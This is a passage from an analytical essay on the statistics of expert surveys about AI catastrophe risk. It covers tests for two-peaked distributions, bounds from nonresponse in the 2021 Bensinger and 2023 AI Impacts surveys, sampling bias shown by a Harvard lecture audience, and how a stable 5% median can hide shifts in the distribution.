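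Some other tests have more power. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a study of whether animals' mating displays come in two distinct forms, also had to work with small samples. It compares the data's dip with the dips of samples drawn from a one-peaked curve fitted to the data, rather than from a flat distribution. This version detects known pairs of groups in smaller samples than the original test does. *Z-Dip* (2025) rescales the dip so that one threshold works for any sample size. It closely reproduces the original test's decisions, so it should have the same trouble with small samples.

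In *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, Hall and York's version of Silverman's test did far better on the small second peak, detecting it in 86% of samples of 50 and every sample of 100. The test requires a known interval that contains all the peaks. Catastrophe estimates must lie between 0% and 100%, so the test would be sensible to run on Bensinger's spreadsheet. But it did poorly on the two distributions that the dip test usually missed, detecting more than one peak in about 17% of samples of 50 from each. Heaps at round numbers could also make the test find peaks that aren't real, and the simulated data had no such heaps.

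### People who did not reply

The effect of unit nonresponse, where invited people don't take the survey at all, is easiest to see by working out the most extreme possibilities. In 2021, 44 of about 117 people replied and 73 did not. If k respondents gave 50% or more, the share of all 117 who would have done so is smallest if none of the missing people would have, and largest if all of them would have. The share must therefore lie between k/117 and (k + 73)/117. On the misalignment question, k is 18, so the bounds are 15% and 78%. (The person who gave a range of 10% to 90% could raise the upper bound to 79%.)

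The distance between the bounds equals the share of people who didn't reply, whatever the respondents said. A large sample doesn't narrow it, as the next table shows.

| Survey | People contacted | Replies | Distance between bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 safety and governance researchers | 135 | 75 | 44 points |
| 2021 long-term AI risk researchers | about 117 | 44 | 62 points |
| 2023 AI Impacts | 18,459 | 2,778 | 85 points |
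| 2026 safety leaders | not published | 59 published | unknown |

When fewer than half of the people surveyed reply, the bounds don't narrow down the median, because the missing people could all have answered 0% or all answered 100%. In the 2020 survey, 56% replied, so the median for all 135 people must lie between the eighth-lowest and eighth-highest answers received, assuming every respondent answered the question. Clarke and colleagues haven't published those two answers.

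Such extreme cases are unlikely, but much milder differences between respondents and people who didn't reply could change the shape of the distribution. The next table starts with the 43 answers to the 2021 misalignment question and adds 74 invented ones, for the 73 people who didn't reply and the one who gave a range. The second column covers the case where the missing people resemble the respondents, the third the case where pessimists were less likely to reply, and the fourth the case where optimists were.

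| Probability | The 43 respondents | Missing people similar | More pessimists missing | More optimists missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 14 | 38 | 25 | 66 |
| 20–40% | 9 | 25 | 16 | 28 |
| 40–60% | 8 | 22 | 14 | 11 |
| 60–80% | 6 | 16 | 19 | 6 |
| 80–100% | 6 | 16 | 43 | 6 |

If the people who didn't respond were mostly pessimists, the full distribution would have a tall second peak that doesn't appear in the responses. If they were mostly optimists, the upper end would be a thin tail, with 10% of people giving estimates of 60% or above, compared with 28% of respondents.

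The apparent group of high estimates might also disappear if the missing answers were included. On the research question, nobody gave an estimate between 30% and 48%, and twelve people gave higher ones. If the 74 missing answers were spread evenly over the scale, about 13 would fall in that gap, more than the twelve now above it.

The survey could also be missing some high estimates. Seventeen recipients worked at MIRI, but only five respondents said they did, and all five gave at least 66% on the misalignment question. If the other twelve didn't reply and would have answered similarly, including them would double the number of answers above 60%. The increase would be smaller if some of the twelve did reply but didn't name an employer.

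Bensinger reported similar response rates for people who received the survey at different times. Counting only respondents who named an employer, the rates were about 30% for those who received it on 3–4 May, 29% for 10 May and 28% for 15–17 May. This is some evidence that having less time before the survey closed on 26 May didn't deter people from replying, but it is little evidence of whether pessimists were more likely to reply than optimists.

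Suppose half of the recipients were pessimists, and 50% of them replied, compared with 26% of the others. The overall response rate would be 38%, as it was in the survey, but about two-thirds of the respondents would be pessimists. If this happened on every sending date, the response rates would be the same across dates despite the bias. Comparing quick repliers' answers with slow repliers' answers would be more useful, since slow repliers may have more in common with people who never reply.

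Item nonresponse, where participants skip particular questions, limited the search for camps most on the question about employers. In 2020, 32 of the 75 respondents didn't name an employer, and in 2021, 17 of the 44 didn't. The comparison between MIRI and other organisations therefore leaves out more than a third of the 2021 respondents. The 2026 survey may also be missing answers from participants who completed it but didn't agree to share their answers publicly. People with unusual estimates might be more reluctant to share them, even anonymously.

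### The list of people to ask

The bounds apply only to the people on the survey's list. A survey that everyone answers can still misrepresent the field if it goes to the wrong people, as a survey of a Harvard University audience illustrates.

In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a talk there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 129 of the roughly 180 attendees took a survey before the talk. This response rate, about 72%, is higher than that of any survey in the table above.

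The audience answered the general AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment, but was also told to assume that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. They chose from seven ranges instead of typing a number. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range and the mean was about 50%.

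The audience weren't AI safety researchers, so their answers aren't direct evidence about the field. But their median was about 2.9 higher in log-odds than the 5% that machine-learning authors gave in 2023, a larger difference than the one between those authors and the safety leaders. The added instruction, the preset ranges and more than two years of AI progress probably explain part of it. Much of the rest probably comes from who attends an evening lecture on a book with that title. Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the subject gave similar estimates to those who knew little, so familiarity alone doesn't seem to explain the high numbers.

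Some answers also changed quickly. After about an hour of talk and discussion, 35 of the survey's 89 respondents chose a different range, 29 of them a higher one. Of the ten self-described experts, none chose a higher range and two chose a lower one. Specialists' answers may therefore be more stable, though ten people are too few to be sure. Any survey of newcomers to AI safety would need to consider what they had recently read or heard.

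### What AI Impacts did about missing answers

The AI Impacts team tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied. In 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to every author whose address they could find and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They sent most people at least four reminders and offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot in which people offered the money were substantially more likely to reply. But the invitation named members of the team and linked to their earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey included questions about extinction.

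On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end of the survey. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace works out a worst case for the extinction questions, in which the least worried 5% of participants dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still a probability of 5%.

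This is a convincing defence of the median, but a weaker one of the distribution's shape. If the missing tenth had all held estimates above 70%, the share of such answers to the general question would rise from at least one in twenty to at least one in seven. Nothing suggests that this happened, but missing answers too few to change the median can still affect a peak in the upper tail.

A bigger concern is that 85% of the people contacted didn't reply. Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. The team found only small links between most of these characteristics and people's views, so correcting for them would probably change little. But people with the same job, region and citation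 count can hold opposite views on AI risk, and public information can't show whether those views affected who replied.

A better check is to look at the respondents who had thought least about smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, though it should have been lower if people worried about AI were overrepresented in the survey. Grace argues that people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it. This is strong evidence that committed AI safety supporters didn't produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about informed sceptics, who would have thought about the subject and then refused to take part.

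Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some ask respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not all AI researchers expect. He also thought the survey focused on how much to worry rather than on carefully analysing the risks.

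Dietterich's objection is mainly to the questions, and he didn't say what probability he would have given. Others with similar objections did take part. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered and later regretted it, because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers. She suspected that people who get less email, often more junior researchers, would be more likely to reply. The lower response rate among highly cited authors is consistent with that.

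In the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to explain why through a link. Only twelve of the tens of thousands of people contacted did so, and two of them cited objections to the likely effects of such research among their reasons. Grace says such objections might account for something like 10% of nonrespondents, though she thinks that unlikely and expects little effect on the results even if it is true.

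In the 2023 survey, 10% of nonrespondents would be nearly 1,600 people, more than half the number who took part. If all of them would have put the probability of extremely bad outcomes close to 0%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the share of answers below 5% on the outcomes question would rise from 42% to 47%. The median would stay at 5%, as Grace expects, but the share of answers close to zero would rise by about eight percentage points. If a separate camp considers catastrophe practically impossible, its answers would be in that group, and a survey that its members avoid would understate its size.

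The median might also be less secure than these checks suggest. About 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. So many people didn't reply that the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done the same. The checks make a huge difference between respondents and nonrespondents unlikely, but a nine-point difference is much harder to rule out.

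### A stable median can hide a change in shape

The AI Impacts surveys have repeatedly found a median of 5%, but opinion can change without moving the median. On the outcomes question, the median was the same in 2022 and 2023, while Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

Because so many people answered exactly 5%, others can move from 50% to 10%, or from 10% to 5%, without changing the median. A group with high estimates could disappear or split in two while the median stayed at 5% every year.

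The upper half of the estimates may have fallen without anyone changing their opinion. The 2023 survey covered more publication venues, but this probably isn't the main reason for the fall, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences had very similar views to the full 2023 sample. Different people may still have chosen to reply in the two years.

The same limitation applies to comparing respondents by how much they had previously thought about smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little about them could have the same median as everyone else but far fewer answers at 50% or above, or many more at zero. Analysts would need to compare the whole distributions to check for such differences.
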